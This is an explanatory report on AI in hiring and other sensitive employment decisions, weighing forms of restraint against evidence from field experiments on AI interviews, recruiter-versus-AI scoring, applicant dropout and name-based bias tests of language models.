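# Using AI for hiring and other sensitive decisions: what restraint protects and what it costs

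## What counts as a sensitive decision, and what forms can restraint take?

Employers have used software to sort job applications since at least the 2000s, at first by searching for keywords. In 2026 AI systems also write job adverts, score CVs and conduct interviews, and some employers consult them when deciding whom to dismiss. Lawmakers and employers have set limits on these uses, from outright bans to a duty to tell applicants that software is involved. This report calls any such limit a restraint. A restraint may protect people from unfair treatment, but it may also take up the employer's time and money or cause it to miss good recruits. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from hiring, which researchers have studied more closely than discipline or dismissal.

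### What makes a decision sensitive

A sensitive decision strongly affects a person's livelihood or rights. Hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal all qualify, while choosing the time of an interview normally does not. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had to draw this line when it questioned employers about automated recruitment in 2025. The resulting report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), explains the nearest legal term, "significant decision", in its introduction. Such a decision changes a person's legal status or rights, or has an equivalent impact on their circumstances, behaviour or choices. Recruitment decisions will usually meet that test.

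It is harder to say when software has made the decision. Many employers open an application form with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the form rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO's *Key findings* does not count this as a decision, because the form applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. Despite this legal distinction, a wrong answer rules out an applicant just as a low score does, and an employer can choose a needless requirement as easily as a bad scoring formula.

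When software evaluates people, it may make the decision or support a person who makes it. Sole reliance means letting the automated output settle the matter without real human judgement. Most of the 37 employers that the ICO contacted thought their tools only supported decisions, but the regulator concluded that 16 of them were probably making automated ones. This shows how easily an organisation can misjudge its own process, though the figure is not a rate for the whole economy, because the ICO picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools. The problem was most visible in rejections. If a tool ranks 10,000 people and a recruiter reads only the top 300 files, the software has rejected the other 9,700 without human review.

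### What AI does at each stage of hiring

The process starts with the advert, which employers draft with text generators and target through advertising platforms. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) describes how targeting can disadvantage women without anyone intending it. Women can cost more to reach, so a campaign that minimises cost may show the job to fewer of them. Headhunting software searches profiles for people who have not applied. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) points out, no later ranking can recover a qualified person who never entered the pool.

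At the application stage, chatbots answer questions and book appointments, and kill questions remove people who cannot take the job. Employers also automate much of the next stage, screening, using AI tools that score, rank or reject applicants based on their CVs, tests or answers. Some tools look for keywords that the employer has chosen, and others compare each CV with an ideal one. Tools that learn from past hiring which features were associated with success may also learn the prejudices of past recruiters. A tool that marks down gaps in employment tends to penalise parents, carers and people with long illnesses.

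Screening can also take the form of a game or personality test. In an example from the ICO, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee roles. It gives everyone who meets the basic requirements a personality assessment because young applicants have little experience to compare. The UK government warned that many such tests lack scientific validity, with or without AI.

In an asynchronous interview, applicants record their answers alone, and people or software score them later. In an AI interview, a system asks the questions live, by voice or in writing. Some tools transcribe what applicants say, but they make more errors with some regional and non-native speakers. Vendors claim that other tools can read emotion and engagement from a face. The ICO found that some employers used software to predict personality from the language and tone of recorded answers, but it found none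 that used emotion detection.

Much less is known about using AI to decide who gets the offer. In 2024 the UK government declined to describe tools for final selection because it understood too little about how industry used them. Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 representative works, with a search that ran to September 2026, and found none establishing that software could safely make the final employment decision. They grade systems by how far the automation extends. The simplest systems extract or rewrite text. The next level recommends people from a fixed list, the third assembles evidence for a recruiter across several stages, and the fourth consists of agents that search and ask questions on their own. The most autonomous agents can contact candidates or change records. Such an agent may interview hundreds of people while a recruiter still decides whom to hire, so how automated a system is and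 who has the authority to decide are separate questions.

### How common these tools are, and why their use is growing

Estimates of AI adoption in hiring differ widely. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, their American association, found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Three months later, the CV-writing site MyPerfectResume polled 1,000 US HR employees for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* and reported that 73% used AI in hiring decisions. Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% already used AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026).

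Some of that spread probably reflects real growth during 2026, and some reflects who answered and what the pollsters asked. Greenhouse also has a product to sell, since it recently bought a company that makes AI interviews. SHRM's 27% is a year old, but it is the safer figure for organisations as a whole. It probably understates how often applicants encounter AI, because 60% of the largest organisations used AI in HR, against 33% of small ones, and large employers handle far more applications.

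Job applicants also use AI, and this has changed screening. *UK jobseekers use AI in applications, but trust humans* (Salivio, 2026) reported that 47% of 739 UK candidates had used it to support applications, and Fortune (2025) reported that three in four US job seekers polish applications with AI. A tool that applies to jobs automatically costs about $20. Each advert on Greenhouse gets an average of 254 applicants, according to *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (Royle, 2026). On LinkedIn, applications rose 45% in a year to 11,000 a minute, according to Semafor's *Recruiters swamped with AI-generated job applications* (2025). Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the result an "AI doom loop", in which stricter filtering leads people to send more applications, which leads employers to filter more strictly still.

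Job applications have also become less informative. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines more than five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace that in April 2023 gave some members a tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job. Before the launch, employers were more likely to reply to applicants with closely tailored letters. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Total hiring and wages did not measurably change. The study covers short freelance jobs, and it cannot attribute the whole fall to the tool because GPT-4 had come out a month earlier. Writing tools have improved a great deal since then, so cover letters are unlikely to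 have become more informative again.

This matters for judging restraint because an employer that gives up AI screening will rarely go back to reading every application carefully. According to Greenhouse, only three in 100 applications reach an interview, and 90% of the employers it polled believed they had rejected real candidates on suspicion that they were fake. The realistic alternative to a flawed tool is often a hurried recruiter, a cruder filter or a job advert that closes after the first day.

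### Efficiency and effectiveness

Employers who praise these tools may mean that they are efficient, filling jobs with less time and money, or that they are effective, selecting people who go on to do well. A lottery that cut 1,000 applicants to 100 in a second would be efficient but not effective, because it would pick people at random. The employers who spoke to the ICO claimed both gains, reporting faster hiring and better retention of the people they hired.

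Employers can quickly see whether hiring is faster, but they need months to see whether it is more effective, and they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. The usual measure of effectiveness is validity, which is how well a score predicts what it is meant to predict, normally job performance. To test this, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had both recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews, then checked a year later which scores had better predicted the applicants' careers. Few employers do anything comparable. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

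A restraint can reduce one of AI's benefits, speed or effectiveness, without reducing the other. If a recruiter must check every rejection, hiring slows down, but the ranking of candidates may be just as good or better. If an employer drops a test that predicts nothing, it loses no effectiveness.

### The forms of restraint, from strictest to lightest

The strictest form of restraint is not using AI at all. Few organisations seem to abstain on principle. Among those in SHRM's survey that used no AI, the most common reason was not knowing what it could do for them (67%), while 49% cited technical worries such as accuracy and transparency. An employer can also abstain for only some applicants. In a UK government example, a buyer learns that a screening tool may disadvantage disabled people and arranges for staff to review applications from anyone who declares a disability.

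A narrower ban prohibits only one technique. Reading emotion from faces is the obvious candidate, since the UK government found little or no scientific consensus that it works. An employer could ban it and still use software to transcribe and score what applicants said.

The next form of restraint is a ban on sole reliance, which permits any tool as long as a person makes the decision. Until 5 February 2026, UK law prohibited significant decisions by software alone unless a contract required them, another law authorised them or the person had explicitly consented. Since then, an organisation may make such decisions on almost any lawful basis if it provides safeguards, and the tighter conditions apply only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Some employers impose the rule on themselves. Greenhouse recommends a checkpoint where a recruiter reviews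 the AI's scores before any candidate advances or is rejected. The protection this gives depends on whether the recruiter ever disagrees with the AI, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

An employer subject to audits and assessments can still automate but must examine the consequences. An impact assessment is done before the tool goes live, to identify possible harm to applicants' privacy, equality or access. A bias audit examines the tool's data and results for differences between groups, and the UK government advises repeating it regularly. Neither stops an employer from using a bad tool unless another rule requires the employer to act on the findings.

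The lightest duties are to notify people and let them appeal. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job in layoffs*). The UK safeguards go further and let people obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. People can't challenge an automated decision unless they know one was made, and most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too vague for applicants to find this out.

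Liability forbids no method itself, but the prospect of paying damages may lead an employer or a vendor (the company that makes or sells the tool) to adopt any of the restraints above. These restraints are ordered only by how much automation each leaves in place. A ban on one worthless technique might protect applicants better than a full ban that hands the work to biased recruiters.

### Measuring unequal results

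An auditor needs something to count, such as how many applicants get interviews. Suppose an employer has 100 interview places and 1,000 applicants, 700 from group A and 300 from group B. An AI screening tool scores every applicant, and the 100 with the highest scores get interviews.

| | Applicants | Interview places | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 85 | 12.1% |
| Group B | 300 | 15 | 5.0% |

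The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass the stage. The impact ratio divides one group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so for group B it is 5.0 ÷ 12.1, or 0.41. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact but does not settle a legal claim. To reach 0.8, this employer would have to interview 26 people from group B and 74 from group A, for rates of 8.7% and 10.6% and a ratio of 0.82. Eleven people from group A would then lose their interviews to lower scorers from group B. How much this hurts the employer depends on how well the score predicts performance.

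The ratio for a single stage can also make a hiring process look fairer than it is. Selection rates multiply from stage to stage, so an employer with a ratio of exactly 0.8 at each of three stages passes at every stage but has an overall ratio of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The calculation also leaves out people who never saw the advert.

US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination that could produce such figures. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice, whatever the intent. For example, the tool might deduct points from everyone with a career gap, and group B might contain more carers. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the protected trait itself, such as deducting points from applicants for belonging to group B. Adding points for belonging to group B would also be disparate treatment, so an employer cannot simply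 adjust the scores until the ratio looks right. It can instead look for what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Dropping the deduction for career gaps would qualify if the new ranking picked out good workers as well as the old one did and excluded fewer people from group B.

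## What do employers gain from AI screening and interviews?

Employers may hope AI will help them process applicants more cheaply and quickly, learn more about each one, and make better hires. The extra information makes hiring more effective only if it leads to better hires. In the largest field experiment so far, AI interviews probably cost slightly less than human ones and led to more people starting work, but they did not make hiring faster.

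### Two tests with real applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large US and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Because assignment was random, later differences between the groups should come from the interview rather than from who applied.

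The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work and past jobs, and both could ask follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants interviewed by the AI were told at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. All applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job. The experiment therefore shows what happens when AI collects the information and people still judge it. PSG had no role in the analysis, although Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there in August 2025, after the experiment ended.

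*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, an online recruitment platform that developed the AI interview tested. Two of the four authors list micro1 as an affiliation. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. Recruiters then get a report that rates each required skill on a four-point scale from "not familiar" to "senior".

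In the first experiment, the researchers advertised four engineering jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. They randomly divided those 1,108 between two groups of recruiters. One group saw each person's CV, an automated CV score and the AI interview report, while the other saw only the CV and the score. Each recruiter made a shortlist. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted and passed or failed them, without knowing which recruiters had picked them.

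The second experiment tested the AI interview in an ordinary hiring process. One advert for a junior engineer drew 34,493 applicants. The researchers invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview before a recruiter looked at their applications, and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group for the hiring manager. The comparison groups also had an automated CV score, so these experiments measure what an AI interview adds to a process that already uses some software.

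### Cheaper processing

Both cost figures are estimates, because neither team had full accounts of what the interviews cost. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in the Philippines at $2.48, after cutting the company's estimate by a third to avoid exaggerating the savings. For an AI interview, they considered three prices based on a comparable vendor's public price list, and added a one-off fee of $10,000. Dividing the fee by the saving per interview gives the number of interviews an employer needs to break even.

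| AI price per interview | Saving per interview | Interviews needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $1.18 | 8,475 |
| $2.06 | $0.42 | 23,810 |
| $3.03 | None (AI costs $0.55 more) | Never |

At the lowest price, 40,000 interviews would save about $37,000 after the fee. AI saves much more where wages are higher. If a human interview costs $6.37, the cheapest AI recovers its fee after 1,972 interviews. An employer that interviews only 200 people a year would still need almost ten years to reach that number, unless the vendor charged a subscription instead. The calculation leaves out the time recruiters spend reviewing AI interviews.

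In their second experiment, Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut the time recruiters needed to fill 35 slots with the hiring manager from about 160 hours to 82. At $55 an hour, this saves about $4,300, more than a typical platform subscription costs. Instead of timing recruiters, they assumed that recruiters review applications in batches of 200 and can stop sooner when more of the people they pick go on to pass. The saving therefore depends on the improvement in pass rates, which the experiment measured only roughly.

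### Faster processing

The AI could call applicants at any hour, which shortened the wait for an interview. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, the median time from application to interview fell from about 12 hours with a human recruiter to about 8 with the AI. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter. That three-day difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062), but there is no sign that the AI made hiring faster overall.

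A recruiter who has just interviewed someone already knows most of what they need to make a decision. After an AI interview, a recruiter still has to find time to go through the recording and transcript. Shein (2025), in *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, reported that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews, but the experiment measured days elapsed, including time in the queue, not minutes of work. The delay matters in this labour market because good applicants often apply to several recruitment companies at once.

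Other evidence on speed is more favourable but less direct. The employers who told the ICO that AI had made hiring faster were describing their own processes, with no comparison group. Ologunoye, Adisa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 79 articles published between 2002 and 2024 in *The resourcing paradox* and concluded that AI greatly speeds up recruitment but may harm an organisation in the long run by alienating candidates and making decisions opaque. The Philippine results suggest that automating one stage may only lengthen the queue at the next, so an employer would need to time the whole process to know whether a tool had made hiring faster.

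### More information about each applicant

Employers have more use for interviews now that written applications reveal less. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) estimates from experiments that giving applicants and entrepreneurs ChatGPT made employers and start-up investors 4–9% less accurate at screening them. However, employers and investors judged people from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those people had ChatGPT. Interviewers can recover some of the lost information by asking follow-up questions that applicants could not have used a chatbot to prepare for.

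The first micro1 experiment tests this most directly, because all the candidates had completed the interview and only the recruiters' information differed. When recruiters saw the AI report, 46% of the candidates they shortlisted passed the final interview, compared with 29% when recruiters didn't see it. The gain before rounding was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5. Only 140 people were shortlisted, so the data are compatible with a true gain of about 1 to 34 points.

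The recruiters with the report chose different people. Their picks had CV scores 5.6 points lower out of 100 but were much more likely to be rated at least "mid-level" in every skill. The CV score could not distinguish these candidates because the best candidates' scores were all bunched near the top of the scale.

In the second experiment, 19 of the 35 people shortlisted after AI interviews passed, against 12 of the 35 shortlisted in the ordinary way. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8, so chance could explain it. Recruiters in the AI group also had more applicants to choose from, which may have helped them find 35 strong candidates. Aka and colleagues ran one simulation in which this advantage added 4.5 points and another in which it added nothing. The AI interview may also have removed less motivated people as well as revealing skills, and the experiment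 was too small to separate the two effects.

Employers can use the report to check what applicants claim. About 21% of the people who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "not familiar". An outside developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown a skill, so the AI probably read the transcripts correctly. Some of these applicants may still not have exaggerated, since a competent programmer can do badly in an interview.

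The extra information seems to be most useful for junior jobs, where CVs are short. The researchers trained models on micro1's past records to predict who would pass the final interview. Given one candidate who passed and one who failed, guessing would pick the one who passed 50% of the time. For junior jobs, a model using the CV score and some basic facts was right 62% of the time, and adding the AI's ratings raised this to 79%. For other jobs, the ratings raised the figure from 78% to 86%. The records cover only candidates whom recruiters had already put forward, so the ratings might be more or less useful among all applicants. Aka and colleagues regard their experimental results, which come from junior technical jobs, as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve.

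In the Philippines, AI interviews also gathered more information. Half of them covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with a quarter of those led by recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel's revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), attributes the gain to "controlled variance". When a company spreads interviews over dozens of recruiters, some skip the question about commuting and others let the conversation drift, so a good applicant may look weak because of who asked the questions. The AI covers the same ground every time but adapts its follow-up questions to each person. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review (*Are AI Interviews Better?*, 2025) that the two kinds of interview lasted about the same time, so longer interviews do not explain the AI's wider coverage.

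This explanation is plausible, but it rests on patterns in the transcripts, and the experiment did not vary how consistent the interviews were. Some of the difference in topics also arises because human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early when the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the job. Only 7% of AI interviews ended that way. Recruiters who stopped early learned less about the applicant, but they may already have known enough to decide.

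In the experiment's human group, recruiters judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they judged interviews they had taken no part in. They scored the AI interviews higher, averaging 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90, entirely because they gave fewer of the lowest scores. When making offers after AI interviews, they also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test. Some of the gain could therefore come from separating interviewing from judging, which an employer could do without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

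### Better hires

Recruiters at PSG did not expect the AI to do well. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed them, 61% predicted that its interviews would be worse than human ones and 48% predicted lower retention. In fact, applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. According to Zhao and Wei, the 2026 revision reports that they were also 18% more likely to start the job and 18% more likely to stay at least a month. The 2025 version, which put the retention gain at 17%, allows a comparison per 1,000 applicants:

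| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

68% of offers after AI interviews led to someone starting work, compared with 65% after human interviews. If recruiters had made more offers after AI interviews merely by lowering their standards, that share should have been lower, because more of the people with offers would have failed the later checks or never turned up.

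The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to stay. In each group, 82% of starters were still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* wrongly describes AI-screened candidates who had started work as 6% more likely to stay. That figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

The value of extra starters depends on how the employer hires. PSG always has vacancies and makes an offer to anyone who meets a fixed standard, so ten more starters per 1,000 applicants means ten more filled jobs. An employer with three vacancies and 300 applicants gains nothing from finding 12% more acceptable people. It needs to identify the best three, and this experiment did not test whether AI interviews help with that. Jabarian thinks current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume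 jobs with structured interviews.

There is less evidence on how well new hires did the work. The podcast's host, Hal Weitzman, asked Jabarian whether talking to a bot is a good test of how someone will treat a customer. The revised paper partly answers this. It found no decline in the productivity of the people hired, but only some of them had performance records, and the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers. So the measured benefit for PSG is more hires of similar quality from the same number of applicants.

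Aka and colleagues did not track candidates after they were hired. A hiring manager's approval is a better sign of quality than a CV score, but managers also misjudge people, and a candidate who does well in one interview may be good at interviews and not necessarily at the job. For AI tools that score CVs, Aka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Bo Cowgill, in which a machine-learning tool selected better candidates than human reviewers did and chose more people with unconventional backgrounds for interviews.

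Vendors tend to describe such results more favorably. Kravitz's *AI-Led Interviews Outperform Human HR Agents According to New Research*, written for Bland, which sells conversational AI, presents the Philippine experiment as a study of over 70,000 AI-led interviews. At most about 50,000 applicants could have had one, counting everyone assigned to the AI and everyone who chose it. The headline also omits that human recruiters made every hiring decision. The experiment never tested what happens when an employer lets a voice agent reject applicants by itself. Neither team's work supports the claim that AI interviews will find more productive workers or people who stay for years.

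### What applicants pay

Employers used to interview only a few finalists because every interview took up a recruiter's time. With AI interviews they can invite everyone, and most of the extra time comes from applicants. In micro1's second experiment, about 6,400 people completed the interview and 35 reached the hiring manager. Aka and colleagues calculate that the applicants spent 4,170 hours on it, or roughly 53 hours for every recruiter hour saved. Applicants in the comparison group spent a few minutes uploading a CV. The employer saved $4,300, or about one dollar for each hour applicants spent on the interview.

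About 75% of the people invited to the interview did not complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist them but in practice ignored them. Losing these applicants might be harmless or even useful to the employer if they were not very interested in the job. Five months later, 16% of them reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the interview and failed it, which suggests that the dropouts were searching less actively. The dropouts' CV scores were only slightly lower, and recorded facts such as education and experience explained less than 1% of the variation in who left. An employer therefore cannot easily tell whether it is losing applicants with little interest in the job or busy ones. In an experiment by Avery and colleagues, an asynchronous interview scored by AI drove away the most qualified applicants in particular.

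Applicants in the Philippines had a shorter interview, and far fewer objected to it. In the transcripts, 5% of the people assigned to the AI ended the call because they did not want to talk to it. Another 7% of AI interviews failed for technical reasons, leaving recruiters with an incomplete or unusable transcript. Newer systems probably fail less often, but an employer still needs a way to re-interview people whose calls fail. Applicants interviewed by AI had no chance to speak to a person before the decision, and they asked fewer questions. In a survey, they rated the conversation as less natural but were about as willing as those interviewed by a person to recommend the company to a friend. Only 14% of recipients completed the survey, so it may have missed some of the unhappiest applicants.

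When PSG let applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. This included 82% of remote applicants and 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre, where a human recruiter was on hand. Convenience probably explains much of this preference, since the AI could interview applicants immediately. Those who chose the AI also scored slightly lower on the language and analytical tests, so it may have appealed to people who doubted their chances with a recruiter.

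Because of that pattern, letting applicants choose their interviewer could put some of them at a disadvantage. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used data from this experiment to model what happens when employers treat the choice as information. In the model, if an employer ignores the choice, more applicants get jobs, including some poor matches. If the employer takes it into account, hiring becomes more accurate, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if they had been assigned an interviewer at random. This remains true even when applicants know that their choice counts. An employer that offers the choice for applicants' benefit would therefore have to hide each applicant's choice from the recruiters who decide whom to hire.

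## Is AI fairer than the recruiters it replaces?

In an experiment where recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same job interviews, the AI shortlisted more women and more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. Tests of general-purpose language models have had more mixed results. Some older models favoured white names, while most recent ones slightly favour Black names or show no preference. Some models also change their shortlists when nothing about the applicants has changed. Judging any of these results requires knowing how employers already treat applicants.

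### How employers treat matched applications

Researchers measure discrimination by sending employers made-up applications and varying the names at random. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%.

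A gap of that size would satisfy the four-fifths rule, the usual US check, even though passing over people because of their names is disparate treatment. Contact rates of roughly 23% and 25% give an impact ratio of 0.92, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Companies also varied widely around the average. The most biased fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating with high confidence. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Gaps were much smaller at companies that made their calls from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that how a company organises recruitment matters. An employer whose recruiters already treat applicants equally whatever their names has less to gain from replacing them than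 one of the 23.

The experiment covers only the first contact for entry-level jobs. It cannot show how recruiters judge people they have seen and heard.

### The same interviews, scored by recruiters and by AI

Avery and colleagues studied that later stage. In spring 2024 they advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited 2,535 applicants to an asynchronous interview with five standard questions, such as how the applicant had handled a stressful situation. Applicants had up to two minutes for each answer.

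Recruiters and AI both scored 1,019 of the completed interviews. The AI tool belongs to an interview platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time. The tool received only a transcript, not the applicant's CV or any recording of their face or voice. Four experienced recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and scored the interviews on the same criteria, without knowing that software was also scoring them.

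The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The AI also scored underrepresented minorities, nearly all of them Black or Hispanic, 0.19 standard deviations above white and Asian applicants. The recruiters scored them 0.14 below. A shortlist of the top quarter of scores would have looked like this:

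| | Share of everyone interviewed | Share of recruiters' shortlist | Share of AI's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The difference was larger in the top tenth, where women made up 58% of the AI's group and minorities 42%. The recruiters gave so many identical scores that their top tenth had the same make-up as their top quarter.

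The recruiters' shortlist was closer than the AI's to the mix of people interviewed. Its impact ratio was 0.84 for women, while the AI's was 0.65 for men, so a four-fifths check would pass the recruiters' shortlist and flag the AI's. The AI's shortlist had more women, which does not by itself make it fairer, but it is the fairer one if those women were better candidates. The best available evidence on that is what happened to the applicants afterwards.

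### What the applicants' later careers show

About a year later, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the people interviewed. They checked whether each person had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and how senior their latest job was.

About 44% had a new job or role. People whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. Among people who had been unemployed, the figures for finding work were 7.9 points for the AI and 1.2 for the recruiters. When the researchers put both scores into one model for new jobs, the AI's figure fell only slightly, to 6.8 points, while the recruiters' fell to 0.9, so the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction. The AI's advantage is clearest for seniority, which the researchers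 had not planned to test, and only borderline significant for the two outcomes they had planned to test.

The AI predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters, but neither predicted them well. The AI's score explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job, compared with 0.6% for the recruiters' score.

None of these is a measure of job performance. A new job shows that another employer wanted the person. Someone who interviews well for one company will probably interview well for the next, so the score may partly measure interview skill. A good worker who didn't change jobs counts as a failure. If other employers discriminate, the measure will also understate the ability of the people they turn away. The AI's scores were about equally predictive for men and women and across racial groups, which is reassuring. However, a score can be equally predictive for both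 sexes and still be too high for one of them. Ruling that out would require comparing how men and women with the same score did afterwards.

The recruiters' scores had familiar weaknesses. Their marks for later answers closely followed their mark for the first, with correlations above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Their marks also drifted during the day and became less predictive. Nearly half of the marks fell between 3 and 4 out of 5. Only four recruiters did the scoring, so others might do better or worse.

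An employer could address some of these problems without AI, for instance by having different recruiters score different answers or by giving recruiters transcripts. Only the recruiters saw and heard the applicants, so some of the difference in who got high marks may come from hiding faces and voices rather than from using AI.

### Who left before anyone scored them

The comparison above leaves out everyone who never recorded an interview. Avery and colleagues asked a control group of 667 applicants only to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of the 94 people invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part. Only 40% of those invited to an asynchronous interview completed it, a rate 53% lower than the control group's.

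Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete an asynchronous interview, while men and women in the control group were equally likely to continue. This made the remaining pool about five points more male, a shift just short of statistical significance. There was no similar pattern by race. Many strong applicants also dropped out. Among applicants with CV scores in the top tenth, 44% completed the asynchronous interview, compared with 92% who continued in the control group.

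AI scoring was not the main deterrent. Telling applicants that AI rather than people would assess their answers changed completion by only three points, which could be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by six points. In a separate survey of 606 people with suitable skills, those shown an invitation to an asynchronous interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% among those shown an invitation to a live one. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. People who thought more applicants had been invited, or who thought the process was less fair, tended to be less willing to take part.

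The recorded format lowered women's share of the top quarter, but scoring by AI instead of recruiters raised it by about 15 percentage points, which more than made up for the loss. An employer might avoid that loss by holding live interviews and having AI score the transcripts, although the experiment did not test this.

### What happens when researchers change the name on a CV

The interview tool was built for one purpose, but employers can also give CVs to a general-purpose language model. Researchers test these models much as they test employers, by changing the name on a CV and keeping the qualifications the same.

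*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) was an influential early test. They added 80 names that signalled Black or white men and women to real CVs, then had three models (E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) rank the CVs for jobs in nine occupations by how closely their text matched the job description. White names came out significantly ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%.

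Those percentages measure how often the models favored one group, but not how strongly. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalyzed the data to measure the size of the gaps. For GritLM, they compared how many white and Black men reached the top 50 for each job. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.04 to 1. It fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases. Gaps wider than a 20–30 split of the 50 places, roughly the threshold for statistical significance, occurred in 21% of cases.

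Even the 55% is less alarming than it sounds. If coin tosses filled 50 places from two equally large groups, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time, because a split of 22 to 28 is enough. The ratio also doesn't show which group came out ahead. The original tests are still good evidence that these models favoured white names, but the re-analysis suggests that the preference was modest in most individual rankings.

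Newer models often lean the other way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method of Kline and colleagues to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model received 24,024 pairs of made-up profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

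GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, almost the same gap as among large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

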